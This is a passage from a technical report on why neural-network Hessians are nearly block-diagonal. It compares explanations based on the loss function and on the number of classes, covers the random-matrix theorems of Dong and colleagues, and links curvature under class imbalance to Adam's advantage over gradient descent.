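Maes and colleagues also tested how the pattern in the Hessian rows depends on the choice of coordinates. They were studying Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately and works less well after a random rotation of all the weights. This global rotation also destroyed the pattern, while rotations that mixed only weights within a block preserved both the pattern and Adam's performance. These results fit the idea that Adam benefits from the block structure but don't prove it, because the global rotation also changes other properties of the problem.

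### Blocks between classes

Dong and colleagues' pictures also include the last layer. With the squared loss, that layer's off-diagonal blocks are always zero, so 100 of the 108 blocks on CIFAR-100 and 500 of the 508 on the Gaussian data would appear for any weights and any data. Only the cross-entropy pictures test whether the off-diagonal class blocks are small.

On CIFAR-100, the last layer also makes up too little of the Hessian for its blocks to show clearly. In the Gaussian experiment, where both layers have the same number of weights, the class blocks stayed visible with cross-entropy until training converged.

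Dong and colleagues measured class-block ratios in softmax regression, a single last layer applied directly to the inputs. They used 1,000 examples of 1,000 Gaussian numbers and drew 1,000 sets of random weights for each number of classes C. The ratio again fell with C as predicted. Pictures in the slides show no block structure at C = 2 and clear blocks at C = 100. This model can't have block structure with two classes because p_1 p_2 = p_1(1 − p_1), which makes every off-diagonal block equal in magnitude to a diagonal one.

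The paper's pictures comparing different numbers of classes are weaker evidence than its ratios. The pictures use one example per class, so the number of examples changes with the number of classes. The ratio measurements keep the number of examples fixed, which isolates the effect of the number of classes.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) made the measurement with the most classes, in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. They trained softmax regression with full-batch Adam on 22,528 synthetic examples. They report 4,095 classes, but the class sizes they list account for only 2,047. The largest class had 2,048 examples and the smallest had two, to imitate the unequal frequencies of words. The inputs carried no information about the labels.

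Kunstner and colleagues then plotted the logarithm of the Hessian's magnitude at several points during training, for a sample of 40 classes and 40 inputs. One plot shows the trace of each block (the sum of its diagonal entries), and another shows single entries. In both, the diagonal blocks were orders of magnitude larger than the others. These plots are more informative than Collobert's because their logarithmic scale separates a ratio of 0.1 from one of 0.001.

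Part of this result follows from the softmax, because the rows of its curvature matrix sum to zero. With 4,095 classes, the off-diagonal traces in a row therefore average 1/4,094 the size of the diagonal one, both before and after training. The zero row sums do not determine how evenly the off-diagonal total is spread across pairs of classes. A few pairs of easily confused classes could have large blocks while the rest are almost zero. A sample of 40 classes covers less than 0.01 per cent of the pairs, so it would probably miss them. The synthetic inputs also make such pairs less likely than in real data, where some classes resemble each other.

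Kunstner and colleagues also examined the last layers of a convolutional network, ResNet18 and a small transformer during training. For these networks, they plotted only the traces of the diagonal blocks, to compare them with the gradient and with class frequency, so the results don't show how large the off-diagonal blocks are in deep networks.

### Blocks between layers

Dong and colleagues found a new pattern in the cross-layer part of the Hessian. In the Gaussian experiment with cross-entropy, this part showed regular stripes at random initialisation, which faded during training while the neuron and class blocks remained. With the squared loss there were no stripes.

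Differentiating the loss shows where the stripes come from. Write u_i for the incoming weights of hidden neuron i, and w_j,k for the weight from neuron k to class j. Let s_i be 1 if neuron i is active on an input x and 0 otherwise, and let y_j be 1 if j is the true class and 0 otherwise. For one example, the second derivative with respect to u_i and w_j,k is

[i = k] (p_j − y_j) s_i x + p_j (w_j,i − Σ_c p_c w_c,i) h_k s_i x

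where [i = k] is 1 if i equals k and 0 otherwise. The first term belongs to the residual term E and the second to the Gauss-Newton matrix G. The first term is nonzero only for the weights that leave neuron i itself. For two neurons and three classes, it fills the cells marked ■:

| | w_1,1 | w_1,2 | w_2,1 | w_2,2 | w_3,1 | w_3,2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_1 | ■ | 0 | ■ | 0 | ■ | 0 |
| u_2 | 0 | ■ | 0 | ■ | 0 | ■ |

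With 8 neurons and 500 classes, the pattern repeats every 8 columns, 500 times. (The formula that Dong and colleagues print for the stripes also sums over the classes and multiplies by the output weights. That gives the gradient for u_i, not the second derivative.)

The second term fills every cell, but its factor p_j is only about 1/500 at initialisation, while the factor y_j in the first term is 1 for the true class. By a rough estimate for this experiment, the stripes therefore start out tens of times larger than the other cross-layer entries. With the squared loss, no small probability multiplies the second term, so the two terms have similar sizes and no stripe stands out.

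Dong and colleagues attribute the fading to p_j − y_j, which approaches zero as the network fits its labels. This can't be the whole reason, because the factor p_j(1 − p_j) in the diagonal class blocks also approaches zero. A further reason may be that p_j − y_j is positive for some examples and negative for others, so its contributions can cancel in the average over the training set, while those of p_j(1 − p_j) can't because they are never negative.

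A network with one hidden layer has only one pair of layers, so it can't show how coupling changes with the distance between layers. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) repeats the 508-block result and reports additional dense blocks in the part of the Hessian that couples distant layers. By contrast, the 2025 slides' examples of near-block-diagonal structure include an approximate Hessian for all 32 layers of the language model Llama-7B. An approximation can leave out some of the coupling, so this example is weaker evidence than a direct measurement.

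Small cross-layer entries of the Hessian may still matter. In GPT-2, Maes and colleagues found that the entries outside the diagonal blocks together account for most of the change in the gradient as the weights move. These entries are individually small, but they far outnumber the entries inside the blocks. A neuron in GPT-2 typically has 768 incoming weights, while the whole model has about 125 million.

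Suppose that every weight changes by a similar amount. If the contributions of the entries outside the neuron have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of their number. The entries within the neuron then dominate if they are more than about 400 times larger than the rest. If all contributions have the same sign, the threshold rises to about 160,000. The slides report a ratio of more than 10,000, which could lie between these two values, so the two findings are compatible if the small entries partly reinforce one another.

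## Is it the loss function or the number of classes that makes off-diagonal blocks small?

Collobert credited the cross-entropy loss for the near-block-diagonal Hessian, while Dong and colleagues credit a large number of classes. In randomly initialised networks, the number of classes C is the better explanation, because the off-diagonal blocks shrink relative to the diagonal ones as C grows, with either loss. But this doesn't explain the clear blocks in Collobert's network, which had only two classes.

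### A factor that shrinks during training

That network has a single output f for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Hidden neuron i has incoming weights u_i, applies tanh, and feeds the output through a weight a_i:

f = b + Σ_i a_i tanh(u_i · x)

The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−y f)), and the network gives the right class the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−y f)). Write t_i for the slope of tanh at u_i · x. For two different neurons i and j, one example then contributes the following to the off-diagonal neuron block:

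- with the squared loss, a_i a_j t_i t_j x xᵀ
- with cross-entropy, p(1 − p) a_i a_j t_i t_j x xᵀ

The off-diagonal blocks for the two losses differ only in the factor p(1 − p), which the squared loss lacks. This factor equals 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Training raises p, so Collobert argued that the factor pushes the off-diagonal blocks towards zero. With the squared loss, there is no obvious reason for the blocks to shrink.

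Collobert also tried a third loss, the squared loss with an extra tanh on the output. With z = tanh(f), the factor becomes (1 − z²)(1 + 2zy − 3z²), which goes to zero as z approaches 1 or −1. Its average size fell during training, as the argument requires. The training errors fit the argument too:

| Loss | Forest | Connect-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| Squared, tanh output | 7.1% | 1.4% |
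| Cross-entropy | 4.4% | 0.0% |

Connect-4 is a two-class dataset of positions from the board game. The two losses with a shrinking factor trained better than the one without. There could be many reasons for this, and the table doesn't show whether the block structure is one of them.

### Why the factor can't separate the blocks

Dong and colleagues object that p(1 − p) multiplies the diagonal blocks as well. In a ReLU network with two classes, the diagonal block of neuron i is the average of p(1 − p) a_i² x xᵀ over the examples that activate the neuron. So when p(1 − p) shrinks, the diagonal and off-diagonal blocks shrink together. Multiplying a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it by 0.04 doesn't make it more nearly diagonal, because the off-diagonal entries are still 80% as large as the diagonal ones.

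The disagreement is partly about whether "small" means small in absolute terms or small relative to the diagonal blocks. Collobert bounded the error from treating each neuron's weights separately. To second order, this error is at most half the sum, over all pairs of different neurons, of the operator norm of their off-diagonal block times the lengths of their two weight changes. The bound goes to zero when p(1 − p) does, but so does the curvature inside the diagonal blocks. A claim that the Hessian is nearly block-diagonal depends on the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal blocks, and the common factor cancels from that ratio, so the loss surface gets flatter without the neurons becoming any more independent relative to its curvature.

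The factor could still affect the ratio indirectly. It differs between examples, giving more weight to those the network is unsure about. If those examples happened to activate only one neuron each, the off-diagonal blocks would shrink faster than the diagonal ones. Neither Collobert nor Dong and colleagues tested this.

Dong and colleagues also point out that the blocks are already visible at random initialisation, before training has raised p. This counts against cross-entropy as a general explanation, but their evidence comes from networks with 100 or more classes. Their untrained two-class networks showed no blocks, so training could still create them in that case.

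The timing of Collobert's measurements is a bigger problem for the argument. The picture of clear blocks under cross-entropy came after a single pass through the data, when p(1 − p) had had little time to fall. In a separate plot covering 100 passes in a network with 200 hidden neurons, p(1 − p) averages around 0.1 to 0.15, about half its maximum of 0.25. Even if this factor multiplied only the off-diagonal blocks, halving them wouldn't make a full matrix look block-diagonal.

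### Block structure with two classes

Collobert's mixture of experts has a factor that separates the blocks. The model's output is Σ_k g_k(x) f_k(x), where f_k is the output of expert k and the shares g_k are positive and sum to one. With the squared loss, the block that pairs experts i and j contains the factor g_i g_j, and the diagonal block of expert i contains g_i². If one expert's share is close to one for a given input, its square is also close to one, and every product of two different shares is close to zero.

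With ten experts and equal shares, each product of two different shares is 0.01, the same as each square. In Collobert's plot, the average product started near 0.01 and fell to between 0.002 and 0.003. If the average is 0.0025, the 90 products add up to 0.225. The products and squares together add up to 1, so the ten squares add up to 0.775, or about 0.078 each on average. The average product is then about 3 per cent of the average square. This network has one output and uses the squared loss, so a block-diagonal Hessian requires neither cross-entropy nor many classes.

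The plain two-class network has no such shares, and Dong and colleagues leave its blocks unexplained. One candidate is the curvature of tanh. The residual term E is zero in the neuron blocks of a ReLU network. With tanh, E adds a term to the diagonal neuron blocks and to no others, because the second derivative of f with respect to two different neurons' incoming weights is zero. For one example this term is

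(slope of the loss in f) × a_i × (second derivative of tanh at u_i · x) × x xᵀ

The slope has size 1 − p for cross-entropy and |f − y| for the squared loss. Dividing it by the factor that all the neuron blocks share, p(1 − p) for cross-entropy and 1 for the squared loss, gives 1/p and |f − y|. Since 1/p is always at least 1, the extra diagonal term can stay large relative to the shared one under cross-entropy. Under the squared loss, |f − y| goes to zero as the network fits its labels, so the extra term becomes small relative to the shared one.

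This would fit Collobert's two pictures and the absence of blocks in the two-class networks of Dong and colleagues, which used ReLU. But the term can be positive for some examples and negative for others, so much of it may cancel in the average. Measuring the two parts of the diagonal blocks in a small tanh network would test the idea.

### Four cases

Dong and colleagues instead start from explicit Hessians for a linear model and a network with one hidden layer, each with the squared loss and with cross-entropy.

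A linear model is a last layer applied directly to the inputs x, so with squared loss its off-diagonal class blocks are exactly zero for any number of classes. The labels don't appear in the second derivatives, so the same is true in regression with C outputs. In the last layer, squared loss therefore guarantees a block-diagonal Hessian, the opposite of what one would expect from Collobert's argument.

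**Linear model, cross-entropy.** With small random weights, no class has an advantage, so every probability is near 1/C. The factors p_i(1 − p_i) and −p_i p_j in the class blocks are then

- on the diagonal, (1/C)(1 − 1/C) = (C − 1)/C²
- off the diagonal, 1/C² in size

and the block ratio is about 1/(C − 1). This is 1 for two classes, 0.11 for ten, 0.01 for a hundred and 0.000008 for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The zero row sums of the softmax curvature already make 1/(C − 1) the average ratio in each row. Random initialisation also spreads the total fairly evenly, so no single pair of classes takes a large part of it.

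With one hidden layer and squared loss, the class blocks are still exactly zero off the diagonal, with the hidden features in place of x. The neuron blocks are less simple. In slides for a 2025 talk, Dong and colleagues study them in networks small enough to check which weights multiply each other. Take two neurons with single incoming weights u_1 and u_2 and outgoing weights a_1 and a_2. If each neuron has its own output, with loss ½(a_1 u_1)² + ½(a_2 u_2)², the second derivative with respect to u_1 and u_2 is zero. If they share one output, with loss ½(a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2)², that derivative is a_1 a_2, and the diagonal entries are a_1² and a_2².

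With C shared outputs, these products add up over the outputs. Write w_c,i for the weight from neuron i to output c, and s_i for 1 if neuron i is active on an input and 0 otherwise. The neuron blocks are

H_ii = (Σ_c w_c,i²) × average of s_i x xᵀ

H_ij = (Σ_c w_c,i w_c,j) × average of s_i s_j x xᵀ

The sum in H_ij is the inner product of the two neurons' outgoing weight vectors, each of which has C entries. If every weight is 1 or −1 at random, the sum in H_ii is exactly C, because every square is 1. The sum in H_ij adds C random signs, which mostly cancel, so its magnitude is about √C. The ratio of the two sums is therefore about 1/√C, or 0.1 for a hundred outputs and 0.01 for ten thousand. More generally, independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular in many dimensions, and become more so as the number of dimensions grows. With one output, as in Collobert's network, the sum has only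 one term, so no cancellation occurs.

**One hidden layer, cross-entropy.** For one example, the number that multiplies s_i s_j x xᵀ in the neuron block is now

Σ_c p_c w_c,i w_c,j − (Σ_c p_c w_c,i)(Σ_c p_c w_c,j)

This is the covariance of the two neurons' outgoing weights over classes drawn from the network's predicted probabilities. On the diagonal it is the variance. If the weights are independent, the true covariance is zero, but an estimate from C classes is off by about 1/√C times the variance. Relative to the diagonal blocks, the off-diagonal neuron blocks therefore shrink at the same 1/√C rate as with the squared loss. The class blocks behave as in the linear model, with an off-diagonal-to-diagonal ratio near 1/(C − 1).

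For two classes, the covariance reduces to p_1 p_2 (w_1,i − w_2,i)(w_1,j − w_2,j). Since p_1 p_2 = p(1 − p), this is Collobert's formula, with the difference of the two logits as the single output. Two points lie on a line, so the correlation between the outgoing weights is 1 or −1, and no cancellation makes the block small. Collobert's factor p(1 − p) is thus part of the two-class case of a covariance that becomes small only when there are many classes.

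### What the theorems state

These estimates treat the probabilities as equal and the data as fixed. Dong and colleagues replace them with exact limits under two assumptions. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians with the same distribution for every class. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance one divided by the number of inputs to the layer (LeCun initialisation). The number of inputs d and the number of examples N both go to infinity while d/N approaches a constant γ, a standard setting in random matrix theory.

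Theorem 1 covers the linear model with cross-entropy. For any fixed C of at least 2, the squared Frobenius norm of each class block, divided by d, converges to a number that depends only on γ and C. If C then grows,

- C² times the limit for a diagonal block approaches γe + 1
- C⁴ times the limit for an off-diagonal block approaches γe² + 1

where e ≈ 2.718. (The printed theorem leaves out the square on the norms, but the ratio derived from it and the proof both use squared norms.)

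One can recover these numbers by hand. Each block has the form (1/N) Σ_n q_n x_n x_nᵀ, where q_n is the factor from the softmax for example n. Its squared Frobenius norm is

(1/N²) Σ_n Σ_m q_n q_m (x_n · x_m)²

For a Gaussian input, x_n · x_n is close to d, so each of the N terms that pair an example with itself contains a factor d². For two different examples, (x_n · x_m)² averages d, and there are about N² such terms. If the factors q_n are independent of the inputs, dividing the total by d gives

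γ × (average of q²) + (average of q)²

Under this initialisation each logit is close to a standard Gaussian Z. The average of exp(Z) is √e, so the denominator of the softmax is close to C√e. This gives an average of 1/C for p_i and e/C² for p_i². The product p_i p_j has average 1/C² and average square e²/C⁴. Putting these into the formula reproduces both limits, since 1 − p_i is close to 1 when there are many classes.

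When the number of classes C is large, the ratio of squared norms is therefore (γe² + 1)/(γe + 1) divided by C², and the ratio of norms is its square root. With as many inputs as examples, γ is 1 and the block ratio is about 1.5/C, or 0.015 for a hundred classes. The simpler estimate of 1/(C − 1) gives 0.010. The theorem's value is higher because random logits make some probabilities several times larger than others. The constant falls from 1.5 to 1 with far more examples than inputs, and rises to 1.65 with far fewer.

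Theorem 2 covers the network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, where m is at least 3 and stays fixed. It gives limits for squared norms averaged over the random weights, because the inner product of two neurons' outgoing weights stays random even with unlimited data. Some pairs of neurons will have much larger blocks than the average pair. The rates are:

| Network and loss | Blocks | Ratio of squared norms | Block ratio |
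|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared | class | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, cross-entropy | class | 1/C² | 1/C |
| One hidden layer, squared | neuron | 1/C | 1/√C |
| One hidden layer, squared | class | 0 | 0 |
| One hidden layer, cross-entropy | neuron | 1/C | 1/√C |
| One hidden layer, cross-entropy | class | 1/C² | 1/C |

The last two columns are easy to confuse because most of the theorem's formulas use squared norms, while the paper's summary gives the rates for the norms themselves.

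For the neuron blocks with the squared loss, C times the ratio of squared norms approaches (1 + 4γ)/(4 + 8γ). With γ = 1, the block ratio is about 0.65/√C, or 0.065 for a hundred classes. The limiting constant is below 1 because a random ReLU neuron is active on half of the inputs, but two such neurons are active together on only a quarter of them.

Neuron blocks therefore need many more classes than class blocks to become equally small. The block ratio reaches 0.015 with a hundred classes in the last layer, but the hidden layer needs nearly 1,900 classes to reach the same ratio.

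The block ratios that Dong and colleagues measured with cross-entropy fell at these rates. The squared norms also approached their theoretical limits as C grew, and in the linear model the random draws stayed close to the theoretical value at each C. So the limits describe networks of ordinary size well, at least with Gaussian data.

### Many small blocks can outweigh a few large ones

The theorems compare one off-diagonal block with one diagonal block. Whether the whole matrix is close to block-diagonal also depends on how many off-diagonal blocks there are. In the last layer, each row of the grid has C − 1 of them, each with a norm about 1.5/C times that of the diagonal block. Squared norms add, so their combined norm is about 1.5/√C times that of the diagonal block, or 0.15 times for a hundred classes. This ratio still goes to zero as C grows, but more slowly than the ratio for a single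 block.

In the hidden layer, each row has m − 1 off-diagonal blocks, and the number of neurons m can be large. With 512 neurons, ten classes, the squared loss and γ = 1, each off-diagonal block has about 3.5 per cent of the squared norm of a diagonal block. Together, the 511 off-diagonal blocks in a row have about 18 times the squared norm of the diagonal block, or roughly four times its norm. Most of this Hessian's squared norm therefore lies outside its diagonal blocks, even though each off-diagonal block is small.

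Theorem 2 excludes this case by fixing m while C goes to infinity. The experiments likewise use 8 hidden neurons and up to 500 classes. An ordinary image classifier with ten classes has far more hidden neurons than classes, so the Hessian of a hidden layer is unlikely to be nearly block-diagonal as a whole, at least at initialisation. A language model usually has more vocabulary tokens than neurons in any one layer, which is closer to the theorem's setting.

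### How the proof works

The hand calculation above assumed that the factors q_n are independent of the inputs. They aren't, because the network computes its probabilities from those same inputs. Most of the proof of Theorem 1 deals with this dependence.

A diagonal block has the form (1/N) X Λ Xᵀ, where the columns of X are the inputs and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the factors p_i(1 − p_i). The squared Frobenius norm of a symmetric matrix is the sum of its squared eigenvalues, so the distribution of the eigenvalues determines the norm. The Marchenko-Pastur theorem, from 1967, gives this distribution for large matrices of this form, provided that Λ is independent of X. The Wishart matrices in Pennington and Bahri's model are the special case in which Λ is the identity matrix.

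The dependence fades as d grows. Given an input x, the logit w_i · x is Gaussian with variance ‖x‖²/d. For Gaussian inputs, this variance is close to 1, with fluctuations of about √(2/d). So the logit has almost the same distribution whatever the input, and the probabilities carry almost no information about the direction of x.

To make this rigorous, Dong and colleagues use a technique from one proof of the central limit theorem, Lindeberg's principle, which replaces random quantities gradually and bounds the effect. The steps are:

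1. Draw a second, independent set of inputs X̃ and compute the probabilities from X̃ instead of X. The Marchenko-Pastur theorem applies to this decoupled matrix.
2. Connect the two versions with X(t) = √t X + √(1 − t) X̃, used only inside the probabilities. At t = 1 this gives the true block and at t = 0 the decoupled one. The square roots keep every entry a standard Gaussian along the way.
3. Follow the average of 1/(λ − z) over the eigenvalues λ, for a complex number z, as t goes from 0 to 1. This function of z, the Stieltjes transform, determines the whole eigenvalue distribution. To bound its change, use Stein's lemma, which states that the average of Z f(Z) equals the average of f′(Z) for a standard Gaussian Z. The contributions that run through the probabilities then cancel, and what remains shrinks like 1/√N.
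4. Apply the Marchenko-Pastur theorem to the decoupled matrix and read off the average squared eigenvalue from the expansion of the Stieltjes transform for large z.

The same procedure works for the neuron blocks, where Λ also encodes which inputs activate the neuron. The class blocks of the network with a hidden layer have a fixed size of m × m, so a theorem about growing matrices doesn't apply. The proof for these blocks instead replaces the inputs to the hidden neurons with independent Gaussians and computes the average squared entries directly.

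### How much credit the number of classes deserves

Dong and colleagues call the number of classes, C, "a primary driver" of the structure in the first version of their paper, from May 2025, and "one primary driver" in the abstract for NeurIPS later that year. The NeurIPS abstract attributes the structure to a "static force" from the architecture and a "dynamic force" from training, which is their name for the process that erases the stripes in the cross-layer blocks. Their theorems cover only the static force, at initialisation.

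The first version also states that large C is sufficient to make off-diagonal blocks small but isn't the only cause. The evidence supports this, though the sufficiency holds under the theorems' assumptions. Collobert's two-class network and mixture of experts show that large C isn't necessary. The slides add that many Hessian entries are zero or weak because the two weights never multiply each other, which doesn't depend on C.

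"Number of classes" is also a slightly misleading name for what matters in the hidden layer, which is the number of outputs. With the squared loss, the neuron blocks depend on the outgoing weights and the inputs but not on the labels, so a regression network with a hundred outputs has the same small off-diagonal blocks. For deeper networks, Dong and colleagues conjecture that the relevant number is a layer's fan-out, the number of neurons it feeds into. If so, the block structure of most layers in a deep classifier would come from the width of the next layer. A layer that feeds 768 neurons would have a ratio of about 1/√768, or 0.04, whether the network has ten classes or 50,000.

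The theorems keep C fixed while d grows, so they describe networks with far more features than classes. Language models have the opposite proportions. The proof's error bound for the decoupling grows like C/√d, which is about 1,800 for GPT-2, with its roughly 50,000 tokens and 768 features. A bound that large guarantees nothing. The decoupling may well still hold, because with many classes the denominator of the softmax hardly varies and p_i depends on the input mainly through the single logit z_i, but the theorems don't prove it for these proportions.

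Unlike the mean-zero Gaussian inputs, ReLU features also share a large common direction. Each w_i has a roughly constant product with that direction, which favours some classes on every input. On a single input, the ratio of block (i, j) to the diagonal block of class i is p_j/(1 − p_i) in magnitude. If the same few classes are favoured on every input, this ratio stays above 1/C for blocks that involve those classes, however many other classes there are.

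The scale of the weights matters in the same way. LeCun initialisation gives the logits a variance of 1 in the linear model. If the variance is v instead, the same calculation replaces e with eᵛ in the limits. With γ = 1 and v = 4, the block ratio rises from 1.5/C to about 7/C. A network that makes confident predictions has logits much more spread out than this, and its outgoing weights are no longer independent. If two neurons learn outgoing weights with a cosine of 0.5, the cancellation that makes their shared block small at initialisation is far from complete, and adding classes with the same pattern of weights doesn't make it more complete. The theorems therefore don't establish what happens to the blocks after training.

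## Do the off-diagonal blocks stay small after training?

In the last layer, the off-diagonal blocks usually stay small after training, as long as the network's remaining errors are spread over many classes. If the network keeps confusing the same two classes, the block that pairs them can be as large as their diagonal blocks, however many other classes there are. With random weights, every class has a probability near 1/C on a typical example. Training raises the probability of each example's own class, and this changes which examples contribute to each block.

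### Frequent classes get larger blocks

Kunstner and colleagues call this change an assignment mechanism. In softmax regression, the diagonal block of class k is the average of p_k(1 − p_k) x xᵀ over all examples, so an example contributes little if its p_k is close to zero. Once a model with many classes assigns examples to their correct classes, most examples with a sizeable p_k belong to class k.

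Let π_k be the share of examples in class k. Let m and S be the averages of x and x xᵀ over all examples, and m_k and S_k the same averages over class k. When all weights are zero, every probability is 1/C, which gives

- gradient for w_k: m/C − π_k m_k
- diagonal block of class k: (1/C)(1 − 1/C) S

All diagonal blocks are then equal, however common or rare their classes are. (The published gradients have the opposite sign.) Kunstner and colleagues next assume that the model gives every example's own class the same probability p, well above 1/C, and gives each other class a probability of order 1/C. Then

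- gradient for w_k: −(1 − p) π_k m_k, plus terms of order 1/C
- diagonal block of class k: p(1 − p) π_k S_k, plus terms of order 1/C

The block now comes mainly from the examples of class k and scales with their share of the data, π_k. The gradient does too, so the ratio of its length to the block's trace no longer depends on π_k.

The leftover terms are negligible only if π_k is much larger than 1/C. For frequencies proportional to 1/k, Kunstner and colleagues show that the C/(log C)² most frequent classes meet this condition, and that they hold nearly all the data as C goes to infinity. With 50,000 tokens, however, these are only the 427 most frequent, which hold 58 per cent of the data.

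Examples of other classes contribute most of the trace of the rarest classes' blocks. Suppose every input has length one and, for each example, the model splits a total probability e evenly among the wrong classes. Then the trace of block k is about e(π_k + 1/C), where π_k is the fraction of examples in class k and C is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and frequencies proportional to 1/k, the most frequent class has 1,000 times as many examples as the rarest, but its block has only about 120 times the trace.

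Measurements by Kunstner and colleagues fit the mechanism. When they trained their softmax regression with Adam, gradient norms and Hessian traces were uncorrelated across classes at the start, then became correlated with each other and with class frequency. The rarest classes deviated slightly because Adam had already brought their predicted probabilities close to 1. With gradient descent, the correlation appeared only for frequent classes, the ones the model had learned. Reversing the sign of all the weights made the correlation between gradient and Hessian negative, so the pattern depends on the model making correct predictions.

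*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* describes the same change in a small transformer with a 256-token vocabulary. The training data followed Zipf's law, so the k-th most frequent word had a frequency proportional to 1/k. The diagonal blocks of the output layer's Hessian had similar sizes at initialisation, but their sizes later followed token frequency. The output layer's Hessian remained nearly block-diagonal.

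Class frequency can affect curvature because frequent classes have more weight in the average and because the network may learn them better. *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) separates these effects by averaging the curvature over a fixed set of images from one class at a time. For one image, the trace of the whole last-layer Hessian is ‖x‖²(1 − Σ_j p_j²). Reweighting the classes changes the average over these images only if the network changes.

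### Why unequal blocks favour Adam

Kunstner and colleagues illustrate the problem for gradient descent with a loss that has one weight per class, Σ_k π_k w_k²/2. Each step multiplies w_k by 1 − ηπ_k, where η is the learning rate. With class frequencies π_k proportional to 1/k, the rate η = 1/π_1 brings w_1 to zero in one step, but w_100 needs 69 steps to halve and w_1000 needs 693. A rate above 2/π_1 would make w_1 diverge. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its gradient, so π_k largely cancels from the update.

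Rare classes matter because together they make up much of the data. If the kth most frequent token in a 50,000-token vocabulary has frequency proportional to 1/k, more than half of the tokens in a text come from outside the 100 most frequent. When Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 with SGD, the loss on the rarest tenth of the data was still higher after 15,000 steps than at the start.

SGD also fell behind Adam when training ResNet18 on an unbalanced subset of ImageNet, with 1,300/k images from the k-th class, rounded up. The two optimizers did about equally well on a balanced subset of similar size. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss, in proportion to 1/√π_k, where π_k is the fraction of training examples in class k, consistently improved SGD.

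Class imbalance alone doesn't slow gradient descent. If all inputs are perpendicular, the model learns each example independently, at a speed that doesn't depend on its class. Gradient descent was slow on rare classes when the inputs had Gaussian entries with mean one, but not when the mean was zero, in which case high-dimensional inputs are nearly perpendicular.

Kunstner and colleagues also proved a result for data in which all examples of a class share one input vector and the vectors of different classes are perpendicular. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent with very small steps reduces the loss of class k like 1/(π_k t), where t is the training time. Sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, reduces the loss exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on π_k. (The published rate is e^(−Ct), but the published solution for the weights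 gives e^(−2t).)

The assignment mechanism assumes the same p for every class, which does not hold under gradient descent. There, the error on class k is about 1/(π_k t), so π_k p(1 − p) is about 1/t whatever the class frequency. Under sign descent, all classes have the same error, so the blocks do scale with frequency. How unequal the blocks become therefore depends partly on the optimiser.

Later theory supports the link between word frequencies and slow gradient descent. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, studied a linear model that predicts the next token from the current one with the squared loss. For a vocabulary of d tokens that follow Zipf's law, the number of steps needed for a good fit grows almost in proportion to d with gradient descent, but only like √d with sign descent. Their predictions matched training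 on real web text. With the squared loss, every diagonal class block in this model is the same matrix of input-token frequencies, so the imbalance is within each block rather than between blocks. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) proves a similar advantage for a softmax model that learns only the overall frequency of each token.

These arguments depend on the off-diagonal blocks being small, because Adam rescales each weight separately and can't correct for coupling between weights. For a quadratic loss with an exactly block-diagonal Hessian, *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* proves that a simplified Adam converges at a rate set by the block with the largest spread of eigenvalues, whereas the rate of gradient descent depends on the spread across the whole matrix.

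### The "dynamic force" between layers

Each stripe in the cross-layer blocks pairs a hidden neuron's incoming weights with one of its outgoing weights. The stripe contains the factor p_j − y_j, which goes to zero as the network fits its labels. The "dynamic force" of Dong and colleagues acts through this factor.

*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* states that the stripes shrink in proportion to the optimality gap, the difference between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. This is correct when the network can fit every label. If the true class has probability 1 − e, every p_j − y_j has absolute value at most e, and the loss is −log(1 − e), which is about e when e is small.

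The stripes disappear because the predictions fit the targets. A zero gradient alone would not be enough to remove them. The gradient for each outgoing weight is the inner product of a stripe with the neuron's incoming weights, so a zero gradient does constrain the stripes. But with 500 inputs and 500 classes, the stripes of one neuron contain 250,000 numbers, and a zero gradient imposes only 1,000 conditions on them.

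Text is never fully predictable, so p_j − y_j stays large on individual tokens in a language model. The stripes can still disappear if the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies in every context, because the positive and negative errors cancel over enough text. Close to that point, the optimality gap grows with the square of the probability errors, so the stripes shrink like the square root of the gap. A gap 100 times smaller makes them only about 10 times smaller.

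The stripes belong to the residual term E, but the cross-layer blocks also contain a part from the Gauss-Newton matrix G. With the squared loss, the G part doesn't disappear when the network fits its labels. In the linear networks of Deng and colleagues, the G part produces the whole gap between the two groups of eigenvalues at the end of training. With cross-entropy, both parts shrink as the network becomes confident, but so do the diagonal blocks. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* reports that in a four-layer network trained with cross-entropy, the dense blocks between distant layers and the stripes between neighbouring layers both disappeared during training.

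*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) tests how much the cross-layer part of G matters for training language models by comparing an optimiser that uses all of G with one that treats each layer separately. On models with 150 million weights, the layerwise version did almost as well for batches of up to 40 million tokens. With 120 million tokens per batch, it needed 1.4 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Cross-layer curvature is therefore small enough to ignore in many settings, but it isn't zero. Both optimisers leave out E, so the experiment doesn't test the stripes.

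*CommuteProp* (2026) reports direct measurements of Hessian entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights. The method divides the model into parts for training on separate machines. The median entry between parts was 0.07 times the median entry within a part, and at the 99th percentile the ratio was 0.05. The largest entry between parts was about half the largest within one (the published ratio is 0.39, but dividing the two entries gives 0.52). A few strong connections between parts can therefore remain even when typical ones are weak.

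### A worked example with ten classes

A small model shows what determines how the last layer's off-diagonal total is split among pairs of classes. The calculation is original to this report and uses the class-block formulas.

Suppose there are C equally common classes and every example of class c has the same feature vector μ_c. These vectors are orthonormal. The network gives the true class probability 1 − e and each wrong class e/(C − 1). Training also produces this even spread on the data in Kunstner and colleagues' theorem, where the logits of all the wrong classes stay equal if the weights start at zero.

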